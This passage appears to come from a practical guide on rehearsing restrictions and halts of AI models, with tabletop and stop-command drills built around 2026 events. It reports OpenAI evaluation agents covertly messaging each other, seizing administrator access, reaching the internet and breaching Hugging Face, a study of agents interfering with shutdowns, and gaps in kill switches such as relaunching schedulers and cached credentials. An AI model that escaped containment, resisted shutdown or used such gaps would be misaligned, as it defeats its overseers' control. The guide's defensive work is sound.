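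Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government allowed a named list of organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic still had to set up access after the approval, and a spokesperson said it was "working to provision" the approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Secretary also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

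The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, and promised to do the same on three cloud services as quickly as possible.

That day, the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tried several routes through AWS. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that one route worked, the global setting returned errors, and one of the two endpoints returned errors in five regions saying the model didn't exist. AWS's launch announcement had included sample programs for both failed routes, so a customer who had copied one might still have been unable to reach Fable 5 after reading that it was back. Classmethod couldn't identify the cause of the errors, and some may have come from its own account settings.

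The model also behaved differently after access was restored. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often.

### A tabletop with the same order and clock

The example team can turn the events of 12 June into a 90-minute tabletop exercise. It needs an engineer who manages accounts, someone who deals with the cloud resellers, someone from customer support and, if possible, a lawyer. The facilitator replaces the company and model names with the lab's own and announces the time of each event as the exercise reaches it. All the injects follow the real events except the one at 7:30, which is invented.

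| Story time | What the players learn | What the facilitator asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | A government official phones, gives the lab 90 minutes to withdraw two models and won't explain why | How do you check that the caller is genuine? What can you prepare before anyone decides? |
| 5:21 p.m. | A letter bars all foreign nationals, including staff, with immediate effect | Which accounts does it cover? Who may still work on this? |
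| 7:30 p.m. | The usual contact at a cloud reseller doesn't answer | Who else there can revoke access, and how will they know that the request is real? |
| 8:50 p.m. | A colleague posts a public notice that access has ended | Who has checked, and how? |
| 9:01 p.m. | A customer writes that the model still answers | Which route is open, and who can close it? |

The first inject tests whether people can prepare to withdraw the model without committing to it. While executives and lawyers debate the decision, engineers can list the routes to the model, write the change that would close them and have a colleague review it. Support staff can draft the notice to customers. If the lab decides not to withdraw the model, it has lost a few hours of work. The answer "we'd wait for legal" is weak unless the player can also say what will be ready when legal replies.

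For the second inject, the facilitator gives each player a sealed card marked "covered" or "not covered" by the order, so that nobody has to disclose their real citizenship or immigration status to colleagues. Anyone with a "covered" card stops helping until the lawyer, or whoever plays the lawyer, decides which tasks that person may still do. Suppose each player independently has a 40% chance of drawing a "covered" card. If only one person can ask the reseller to revoke access, the lab has a 40% chance of losing that person. If two people can, the chance of losing both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The real risk could be higher, because the order may cover everyone on a small team in a foreign office.

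The players should then try to avoid a total shutdown. The facilitator asks which users they could confidently keep connected, and what evidence they have. Collecting passports from every user would be expensive and would leave the lab with a lot of sensitive data to protect. Keeping a list of organisations the lab has already vetted would take less work, and Mythos 5 returned through a similar list. But the government wrote that June list, and a lab can't assume that officials would accept its own.

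The note-taker records six times separately:

1. The order arrives.
2. Lawyers settle what it means.
3. Someone tells the engineers to act.
4. The first route closes.
5. The last route closes.
6. Someone proves it.

The lab should record the same six times during a real restriction. With them, Anthropic could distinguish legal delay from technical delay on 12 June, which outsiders can't do.

### A dry run that counts open routes

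The dry run tests the part of the plan that engineers control. The team creates five test accounts with the same access as ordinary customers, then revokes that access and checks every route. Five comparison accounts keep their access throughout. The team uses a test copy of the account system if the lab has one. A reseller's service has no such copy, so testing it is a small game day and needs the reseller's consent as well as the usual notice to security staff.

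Listing the routes to a restricted model may take longer than testing them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to customers, mentions direct logins, programs that call the model, internal tools, autonomous agents and secondary platforms. It also recommends checking aliases and fallback rules. An alias such as "latest" may lead to the restricted model without naming it, and a fallback rule may send requests there when another model is busy. The team running the drill can also ask who controls each of the five kinds of route.

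The procedure has five steps:

1. Use every route from every account before revoking anything, so that a route that never worked doesn't count as closed.
2. Revoke the test group's access by following the runbook exactly.
3. Try every route once a minute for an hour and log each answer.
4. Check that the comparison accounts still work, and that the test accounts can still reach other models.
5. Restore access and try every route again.

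Suppose the lab has 12 routes to the model. Four are still open five minutes after the command to restrict access, and two are still open after an hour: an agent that starts each night under a shared account, and a second endpoint at a reseller. The team should report "two routes open after an hour" and name the owner of each, rather than report that 83% of routes are closed, because a person needs only one open route to use the model.

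An error doesn't prove that the block worked. Classmethod got three different failures on its routes, including one about a data-retention setting. The team should therefore write down beforehand which refusal it expects and treat any other error as unexplained. Willison's final error was a clear message that Fable 5 wasn't available, with a recommendation to use Opus 4.8.

A normal answer doesn't prove that the route is open, because a substitute model may have written it. Asking the model for its name may not help. When Classmethod asked Fable 5, it replied only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, which would also be true of Opus 4.8. The serving system's logs are a better source for identifying which model answered.

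The test should also include stopping work that is already running, both an agent halfway through a task and a conversation opened before the revocation, since an open session may outlast the account's access.

### Rehearsing the return and the customer notice

Before revoking any access, engineers should save a copy of the existing permissions. Without it, they may restore access to "all accounts" and readmit people the lab had banned for misuse. They should also check the copy before using it, because staff may have left and customers may have cancelled during the restriction.

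The team can rehearse a staged return with its five test accounts. It restores two, tries every access route, and confirms that the other three remain blocked. Then it blocks one of the two again, as the government's letter of 26 June would have allowed officials to require, and finally restores all five. A lab that can only switch a model on or off for everyone will fail at the first stage, and the drill lets it discover this before a regulator sends a list.

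Customers need to know which models they have lost and when, which ones still work, and whether they must change anything themselves. On 12 June, Anthropic and AWS both said that other models were unaffected, and the error message Willison received linked to Anthropic's statement. Such a link helps because many programmers first learn of a restriction when their software fails. The notice should also advise customers to test a substitute before relying on it, given the failures Kondratiuk describes.

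Some users depend on an intermediary for news of a restriction. Netlify, a web hosting company, resold access to Fable 5 through its AI Gateway. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify reported failing requests at 4:25 a.m. Eastern on 13 June, almost six and a half hours after Willison's access ended. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, although Fable 5 didn't return for another two weeks. Netlify may have meant only that it had nothing left to fix, but a customer could have thought the model was back.

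The team can test its notice on a colleague who took no part in the drill. The colleague plays a customer whose product uses the restricted model. They have five minutes to explain what they would do next and how they will learn that the model is available again. If they can't, thousands of customers would send support staff the same questions at once. The team should also ask each reseller how quickly it would pass the notice on, and to whom.

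The lab must also decide whether to warn customers before it cuts them off. Even 30 minutes' notice would let a hospital or a bank move to another model in an orderly way. But if the lab suspects a customer of using the model for an attack, a warning could give them time to finish it. The runbook can settle this by allowing advance notice for a general withdrawal and forbidding it when the lab suspects misuse.

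## Rehearsing a halt to a model or a training run

Unlike a restriction, which leaves the model running for some people, a halt has to stop everything that is running and keep it from restarting automatically. A powerful AI system runs across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out, so engineers have several things to stop. Someone also has to decide that they should stop them.

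### What engineers have to stop

| What the lab is halting | What the stop command does | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A model that serves customers | Takes the model off the serving machines | Requests the machines have already accepted, and copies at cloud resellers |
| An evaluation | Ends the test runs in progress | The launcher that starts the next batch |
| A fleet of agents | Ends the agents' processes, or cuts off the model behind them | Other agents they started, passwords they hold and tasks they queued |
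| A training run | Ends the job on the cluster | A scheduler that relaunches the job, and other jobs that use its saved checkpoints |

A request to a served model may finish even after it is cancelled. An answer on the Microsoft help page *Unexpected behavior in background responses API* describes cancelling long background jobs as "best effort", because the machines may complete a job they have already picked up. That hardly matters for one chat reply, but it could matter for a job that runs for an hour.

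A training run periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model as it stands. Engineers can kill the run at once and lose all work since the last checkpoint, or let it save first, which keeps it running for a few more minutes. Suppose a run on 5,000 chips saves every two hours. Killing it at a random moment loses one hour of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours, and twice that at worst. The team can calculate this loss beforehand, so that nobody has to guess it during a halt. Checkpoints also make a halt harder to complete, since anyone with access can load one and start the model somewhere else.

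Credentials can still work after the agents that used them have stopped. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends giving each agent its own key and revoking that key on the provider's platform. The agents in OpenAI's July incident shared a credential with many other workloads, so revoking it would have interrupted all of them. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found key material that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to regain administrator access.

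A stop command cannot recall work already sent to outside systems. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so somebody has to find out whether it is pending or complete. The article also cites August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to cut network access and the link between agents and the machines running their models. Security companies have begun to sell similar controls. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a product that ends an agent, blocks it from relaunching and cuts off its network access.

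OpenAI's Control Room stops a research job by cutting off its access to model output. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job gets an ID, which it must send with each request to a model. The software running the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if the job has been ordered to stop. A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because a cache stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule already covered research on frontier models in November 2026 and was due to cover the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

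This is a strong design, but it performs only part of a halt. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may keep running without any further model output, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results. A script that an agent wrote before the order might therefore still finish, using passwords that still work. Control Room may also be unable to stop pretraining, because a model in pretraining learns from existing text and doesn't need to generate any. A drill should check for running processes as well as model output.

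### OpenAI's response from 27 June to 29 July

In July 2026, OpenAI had the means to stop an evaluation, but for more than three weeks nobody used them on the right one. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using an unofficial message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- **27 June:** A security tool flagged agents probing the network inside the research environment. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation of hacking ability. They found that the agents were using a shared software store as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required.
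- **5 July:** The software store had crashed the night before. Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
- **7 July:** Cyber evaluations resumed on a rebuilt store.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again by another route.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **17 July:** OpenAI, having read Hugging Face's announcement of a breach, contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.
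- **19 July:** A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the evaluation's runs at 17:37.
- **20 July:** OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and carried out its initial containment.

Initial containment came 23 days after the first alert. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The on-call staff on 27 June investigated the alert and correctly identified its source. Agents in a test of hacking ability will probe networks, so the staff may have thought the test was working as intended. Their mistake was letting the activity continue because they could explain it.

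The leaders who oversaw the repairs of 5 and 6 July also didn't know what their colleagues had seen. One team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call staff had seen it in June. But OpenAI says neither the board's existence nor the significance of agents communicating with each other was apparent to these leaders, who were responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI interrupted its evaluations on 5 July, and the agents found another route within about a day of the restart. Some of them used a model that had been in training while the earlier message board was active, so repairing the software store might not have removed their habit of looking for one. An earlier stop would have helped mainly if it had led somebody to connect the May and June observations.

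The stop command's performance is harder to judge because the published timeline doesn't separate the time spent deciding from the time spent on technical work. Five and a half hours passed between the alert of 19 July and the first stops, and in that time agents gained further control over OpenAI's research systems. For comparison, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers from one of its evaluations on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But the institute had deliberately given those agents internet access, and its evaluation had only 122 runs.

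OpenAI then had trouble finding every copy. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down. On 29 July, they found another checkpoint from the family in light use and shut that down too. A team that rehearses a halt should search for copies independently, because people can only report the copies they know about.

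The order of these failures matters when a small team chooses what to rehearse. Judgement failed first, then communication, and only later did the lab learn how complete its stop was. A technical drill alone would have practised a command that nobody on 27 June thought they needed. Oren Perez found something similar in a much broader set of cases, in a paper on stopping AI agents summarised in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. About 80% of 1,213 AI incidents had no usable stop, and in four out of five of those the missing element was legal rather than technical. This is weak support, since most of these incidents presumably had little in common with a lab halting its own model.

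### OpenAI's new rules, and a stop that failed

OpenAI's monitoring rules allow 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 for staff to rule out a false positive before they pause the work. Neither period sets a time limit for stopping a run. If both are used in full, an hour passes before anyone gives the order, and the 35 seconds for Control Room are added to that hour.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the output it covers. In August it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, a newer model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities.

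The pause rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is an improvement on June, but it might not have changed the decision of 27 June. The agents really were probing the network, so that alert was not a false positive in the ordinary sense. A responder could still decide that probing is normal in a hacking test and close the alert as false. To prevent this, the rule needs another sentence, such as "Activity outside the test's own machines is never a false positive, whatever the test is for."

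In the technical report's section on incident response, OpenAI says it will add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident plan. The protocol will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. These are the right gaps to fill, but the published text doesn't name anyone who holds these decision rights. A tabletop drill inside the company could test whether staff know who does.

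On 20 September, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot, which tested OpenAI's rules again. The monitor and the first reviewer responded quickly, but the automatic stop then failed. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

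This time the automatic stop failed, and that contributed to an error of judgement. Because the run was still going, people apparently thought it might be allowed to continue. A runbook can prevent this by stating that if an automatic stop doesn't work, the on-call engineer must stop the run by hand before investigating. The team can rehearse this by disabling the automatic stop on a test job, without telling the responder, and timing how long the job keeps running. The responder should have agreed beforehand to take part in some drill that week.

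The September run is more useful to study than the startup's kill switch that Tom's Hardware mentions, because there seems to be no public account of why that switch failed. Control Room should make a repeat of September less likely, but it shortens only the last step. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act would also leave that problem to companies. The bill would require them to keep the ability to shut down their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

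### A tabletop on the decision of 27 June

A team can rehearse this judgement in an hour with four players and a facilitator. Each player gets a card containing only what that person could have known on 27 June.

| Player | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| On-call responder | A security tool has flagged agents probing the network. The traffic comes from an evaluation of hacking ability. The agents are leaving each other messages in a shared software store and using it to reach other systems. |
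| Owner of the evaluation | The test runs without the usual safeguards, on purpose. Stopping it now would lose a day's results. |
| Researcher on another team | A month ago, your team saw an agent using a similar message board, and some agents reached the internet when they shouldn't have. Mention this only if someone asks you. |
| Head of incident response | You are in another meeting and will join after 35 minutes. |

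The lost day of results is invented, and the rest follows OpenAI's account. The cards omit the administrator access that the agents gained on 26 June, because responders didn't find evidence of it until 5 July.

**The decision (minutes 0 to 25).** The responder must decide whether to let the evaluation run, pause it or end it. The facilitator asks what evidence would change the decision, who else might have relevant information, and who may overrule the owner. A good answer might be, "I know where this comes from, but I can't say why they need to reach other machines. I'm pausing it until the owner shows me that the test allows that." Letting the run continue can also be a good answer if the responder names a condition for stopping and a time to check again. "It's a hacking test, so that's expected" is a weak answer because the responder would say the same if the agents were escaping.

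The group can use a rough calculation to discuss the cost. Suppose a day's pause costs $40,000, an escape would cost $10 million, and pausing would prevent half of all escapes. Pausing is worth the money if the chance of an escape is above

$40,000 ÷ (0.5 × $10,000,000) = 0.8%

Under these assumptions, a responder should pause even when 98% sure that all is well. But if 50 alerts like this arrive each month, pausing for all of them costs $2 million, and the owners of the evaluations will soon want exemptions. The team may therefore pause for an hour instead of a day, or agree on a narrower trigger.

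**The note (minutes 25 to 35).** The responder writes up to five sentences for the head of incident response.

**The restart (minutes 35 to 50).** The head of incident response joins and reads the note, with no other briefing. The facilitator then moves the story forward eight days. The software store has crashed, engineers have rebuilt it, and the owner wants to resume the evaluation. The head has to decide what must be true before it resumes. If the note doesn't mention the message board, the head will probably approve a restart once the store works, much as OpenAI restarted on 7 July. If the note leaves out the researcher's information from May, the facilitator reveals it now and asks why it was left out.

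**The debrief (minutes 50 to 60).** Players discuss what the responder could have asked and who should have received the note.

Hindsight is the main threat to this exercise because everyone at an AI lab knows how July ended. The facilitator should change the setting, for example to a coding evaluation in which agents leave notes in a shared folder. It also helps to write a second version that ends harmlessly because the test's designers had allowed the agents to communicate. The facilitator tosses a coin to choose the version and doesn't reveal the ending until the debrief is over. Players who know that half the stories end well can't justify stopping everything just by calling it caution, and the group has to judge the decision by the evidence on the cards.

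### A technical drill with 400 jobs

The stop command needs its own drill, because a team may correctly decide to halt a model or training run and then find that the command doesn't work. Security Magazine reports that 56% of organisations don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security emergency, and only 12% have tested a controlled shutdown. Those figures aren't specific to AI labs, which may do better.

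Suppose the owners of a lab's test cluster agree to let the five-person team start 400 small, harmless jobs. Each job carries the drill's number and has its own password to a dummy service. It also writes the time to a separate log every ten seconds, so the team can tell whether it is still running without relying on the control page. Some jobs start a second job, some save checkpoints, and 20 have queued a message in a mail system for delivery to a test mailbox later that morning. The team should use every method that staff normally use to launch work, since 400 jobs launched the same way would test only one route.

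The team also starts 20 harmless jobs without the drill's number. If any of them stops, the command is affecting jobs it shouldn't, and the team aborts the drill.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Check that all 400 jobs are writing to the log and that all 400 passwords work.
2. Give the stop order exactly as the runbook describes, and note the time.
3. Count the running jobs from the log after 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes.
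4. Try every password at the same times.
5. Check the test mailbox for messages that arrived after the order.
6. Restart some of the jobs, then the rest.

An invented result might look like this:

| Minutes after the order | Marked jobs running | Passwords that still work | Messages since the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 1 | 37 | 400 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| 15 | 8 | 15 | 20 |
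| 60 | 8 | 0 | 20 |

Ten minutes after the order to stop, the scheduler relaunched eight of the 400 jobs because the stop command had made them look as though they had crashed. A team that stopped counting after five minutes would have reported a complete success. The relaunched jobs had new job numbers, so a search for the original 400 numbers found nothing. The team discovered them only because they still carried the drill's number and wrote to the log. The runbook should tell the engineer to turn off relaunching for these jobs before ending them.

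Eight jobs out of 400 is 2%. At that rate, 400 jobs would come back on a cluster with 20,000, but only if the marked jobs resemble the real ones. If all eight came from the same template, the team has found one fault rather than eight, and should count how many real jobs use that template. A lab with a system like Control Room should also check what happens when a relaunched job asks for a new ID. If the job gets one automatically, blocking the old ID achieves little.

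The 15 passwords kept working because part of the dummy service caches a successful password check for half an hour. Anything that had copied a password could still have used it during that time. All 20 messages went out after the order because the mail system had accepted them before the jobs stopped. The team needs a list of the outside systems its agents can write to, and someone to call at each, because stopping jobs faster won't fix this.

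The team stops the eight remaining jobs before restarting anything. It then restarts 40 of the 400 from their checkpoints, with new passwords, and checks that each resumed from the right checkpoint and that the old passwords still don't work. If so, it restarts the other 360, lets them finish and deletes everything labeled with the drill's number. The team then corrects the runbook and repeats the drill, because the new instruction to the scheduler may also have a fault.

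An outside reviewer could also check a dated table like this one. Financial Express reports that California's governor issued an order on 18 September asking for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms, whose effectiveness independent bodies would continually verify.

### Stand-down drills for groups of agents

The 400 jobs do nothing to keep themselves running, but agents might help each other continue. For this reason, a November 2026 article in Homeland Security Newswire proposed a stand-down drill, in which an organisation checks that a team of agents has lost its access and stopped working. The article is for organisations that use agents, especially in defence and critical infrastructure, and it would make passing the drill a condition for giving agents any access. It argues that buyers can ask whether today's agents can be stopped under pressure without first settling the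 debate about long-term risks.

The proposal contains few practical details, but Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* suggests some for companies that run broadband networks. In the drill, an employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, with a notice to a supplier and an account update waiting in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded everything. Tsipursky also recommends that delegated tasks inherit the limits of the agent that created them, including when its access expires.

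A lab could combine the two ideas in a test environment:

1. Give ten agents a harmless shared task, and let them delegate parts of it and queue actions for later.
2. Halfway through, tell all ten to stop, but leave their access in place for five minutes. Record what each one does.
3. Withdraw their access and end their processes.
4. Check the queue, the passwords and the network log.
5. Repeat the drill, but stop only one agent and watch the other nine.

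The second step tests whether the agents stop when told, and the third tests whether the team can force them to stop. A lab should report the two results separately, because if all ten agents obey, the team still doesn't know whether its controls work.

The last step matters because agents may interfere with another agent's shutdown. In a September 2026 study, also described by Financial Express, Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff tested 17 models for this behavior. They saw interference in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. The study used controlled environments, so it doesn't establish that agents at work would resist a real shutdown, but the gap is wide enough to justify testing agents in groups.

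Organisers should be careful about what they count as resistance. If one of ten agents is shut down, the other nine may take over its task without aiming to defeat the shutdown, just as well-designed software reassigns a task when a worker disappears. The dangerous work would still continue, so the order to stop should cover the task as well as the agent, and the runbook should include steps for cancelling a task that several agents share.

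### Deciding when to restart

OpenAI paused work on its models more than once in 2026, and each time it had to decide what would justify a restart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that had behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. OpenAI withdrew access to the model, then turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's training and began to monitor whole sequences of its actions before restoring limited access.

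The August pause came after the Hugging Face incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, tested them with attacks and expanded monitoring. It had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and it assessed these workloads one at a time before letting them resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued throughout.

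When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. The company first wanted to train at a smaller scale, assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Many Astra workloads were also waiting for safer environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work there first. A lab that halts everything also halts its safety research, so it is worth deciding in advance the order in which work will resume.

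After the September escape, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models. It sent teams of agents to attack the research environments, and the agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times reports that the models returned to use without internet access, and that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Control Room followed in November, more than five weeks after the restart.

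OpenAI reported that its attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while evading the monitors. This is a fairly modest standard, because a determined agent might still find a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect, as the monitor did in September. By that standard, a safe restart depends on how quickly people act on an alert, which the attacks on the environment didn't necessarily test.

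In general, OpenAI's published conditions describe the kind of evidence it wanted but not how much would be enough. "More evidence of alignment" could mean a day's tests or a year's. A company under pressure to resume can easily persuade itself that it has enough, so a team should write its restart conditions before the halt, when nobody is waiting for the answer. For the evaluation in the tabletop, they might be:

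- Someone who doesn't work on the evaluation can explain every action that caused the halt.
- The team has asked every group that runs the same model whether it has seen anything similar.
- Agents given a full day to repeat the escape have failed, and the monitor flagged every attempt within 15 minutes.
- A stop drill on the repaired system left no job running after an hour.
- A named person outside the project has approved the restart in writing.

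The team can test such a list against OpenAI's restart of 7 July. The first condition would probably have delayed the restart, because nobody had yet explained why agents in separate tests were writing to each other. The second might have brought in the team that saw the message board in May. The third would have had a fair chance of exposing the new route, since the agents found it in only about a day.

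## Scoring a drill and judging whether drills work

A restart condition such as "no job left running after an hour" is only useful if the team measures it the same way every time. The same is true of any claim that a lab can monitor, restrict or halt a model quickly. Six measures cover most of what a small team needs:

| Measure | What to count | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Minutes from the first signal to the order | Starting the clock when somebody opens the alert |
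| Time to effect | Minutes from the order until the last route or job closes | Stopping the clock when the control page looks clear |
| Time to verify | Minutes from then until an independent record proves it | Accepting the control page as proof |
| Coverage | Share of routes or jobs that the intervention reached | Leaving out routes that nobody had listed |
| Dependencies found | People, permissions, tools and systems missing from the runbook | Counting problems the team already knew about |
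| Repairs on time | Share of repairs that work by their due date | Counting a closed ticket as a repair |

A team can also score what people did. In *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education*, Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2026) graded student teams in cybersecurity tabletops by milestones, events fixed beforehand such as blocking a malicious website. A script gave two points for each important milestone and one for each secondary one. One exercise had 5 important milestones and 12 secondary ones, so a team that missed two important ones could still have earned 18 of the 22 points, or 82%. They kept the important and secondary scores separate, and a lab should too, because notifying support staff doesn't make up for leaving the last agent running.

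Švábenský and colleagues also warn that feedback loses value if participants wait days or weeks for it, because they forget what they did. One page of feedback within two working days is better than a thorough document a month later.

### A one-page after-action report

Suppose the five-person team holds a game day on stopping internal agents, with the consent of everyone whose systems it touches. Its after-action report might look like this:

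| Drill 7 | Stopping internal agents, Thursday 14 January |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the on-call engineer stop a group of agents, and prove it, within 30 minutes of an alert? |
| Limits | Live internal platform, 12 harmless agents planted by the team |
| Prediction | All 12 stop within 5 minutes of the order |
| Time to decide | 19 minutes (11:00 to 11:19), including 12 spent looking for someone to approve the order |
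| Time to effect | 22 minutes (11:19 to 11:41), although 11 agents had stopped by 11:22 |
| Time to verify | 11 minutes (11:41 to 11:52), using the network log |
| Coverage | The stop command reached 3 of the 4 tools that staff use to start agents |
| Surprise | From 11:22 the control page showed no agents, but one started from the notebook tool was still running |
| Dependencies found | The one engineer who can end notebook jobs by hand, and a colleague who can read the network log |
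| Not tested | Nights, an objecting researcher, agents that try to keep running |

| Repair | Owner | Due | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in the runbook that the on-call engineer may stop an agent for two hours without approval | Ines, security operations | 21 January | A different on-call engineer finds the rule within a minute |
| Let on-call staff read the network log | Tomas, networks | 28 January | An on-call engineer opens it from home |
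| Connect the notebook tool to the stop command | Karl, notebook tool | 4 February | A planted notebook agent stops within 5 minutes |
| Repeat the drill | Ruth, monitor team | 18 February | All 12 agents stop, with proof, within 30 minutes |

The response took 52 minutes against a target of 30. The search for approval took 12 minutes and the notebook agent took 19, so fixing those two faults could cut the total to about 21 minutes.

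The team reports coverage by tool because the share of agents that stopped promptly would be misleading. That share was 92% (11 of 12), but only because the team happened to start just one agent from the notebook tool. If it had started six there, the same fault would have lowered the share to 50%.

The team also leaves out the name of the engineer who spent 12 minutes looking for approval. This is part of blameless review, in which investigators ask why an action made sense to the person at the time instead of looking for someone to punish. In a panel discussion published by Communications of the ACM, John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy describes a "substitution test". Reviewers give an engineer who wasn't involved the same information the original engineer had, and ask what they would have done. Allspaw says they almost always answer that they would have run the same command.

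For drill 7, the team could show a second on-call engineer the alert and the old runbook. If that engineer also looks for approval, the problem is in the runbook. The repairs still have named owners, so people remain responsible for getting them done. Allspaw has publicly promised never to fire anyone for taking down a site he is responsible for. The five can't promise that to another team's staff, but they can control what they write down.

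### Telling a useful drill from a performance

*Emergency planning and management in health care*, a paper on research priorities, observes that exercises tend to rehearse well-anticipated events that run to plan, and warns that they can be superficial. A lab's drills can have the same problem, and an outsider can often detect it from the written record.

If nothing in a drill surprised anybody, it may have been too easy. A repeat drill after a repair should go as predicted, but if the first drill on an unfamiliar system does, the organisers probably picked something they already knew would work. The team can guard against this by writing down beforehand how likely it thinks a failure is. If everyone writes 1%, a success will teach them very little.

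Another sign is that the write-up omits how long the response took. "We successfully halted the model" could describe a halt that took four minutes or four hours, so nobody can later tell whether the lab has become faster or slower.

If the same fault turns up in two drills, somebody recorded it without repairing its cause. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) note in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident* that health services often learn the same lessons repeatedly from exercises and real incidents. They distinguish single-loop learning, which corrects one process, from double-loop learning, which also questions the policy behind it. Connecting the notebook tool to the stop command is single-loop learning. If the next drill finds another unconnected tool, the lab needs a rule that nobody may release a tool for starting agents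 until it is connected to the stop command.

Organisers may also choose scenarios they expect to go well. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East and Africa*, participants rated exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is much of the reason to hold them. The five could prepare three scenarios from the unknowns on their dependency map and let somebody outside the team choose among them.

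A drill is also just for show if nobody fixes the problems it finds. Google's organisers spend a couple of weeks after each exercise sorting about a thousand problems. Kripa Krishnan told the panel that they can then close 80% to 85% of them with little effort, once the right people have the right information. Follow-up seems less consistent in hospitals. In *A national study of in-hospital preparedness for Mass Casualty Incidents and disasters*, only 41 of 97 respondents reported a structured evaluation after exercises. Clinics in *Hospital disaster planning in south-western Germany* said that they had fixed faults or changed their plans in about 70% of cases. All these figures are self-reported. Krishnan counts a single test as really successful only if everything works when Google repeats it.

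### The incentive to report success

Most people in a drill want it to go well. The platform's owners don't want a fault on record, and the five want to be invited back. But a safety team may also be tempted to exaggerate, because an alarming result helps it ask for resources. The team can limit both temptations by setting the pass mark beforehand and taking times from logs. Somebody from neither team should count the jobs that are still running.

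*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) recommends one main aim for each exercise, since several aims can conflict. Finding faults conflicts badly with grading a team, because system owners will agree only to drills they expect to pass if a manager uses the results in performance reviews. The five should therefore ask that nobody use the results that way.

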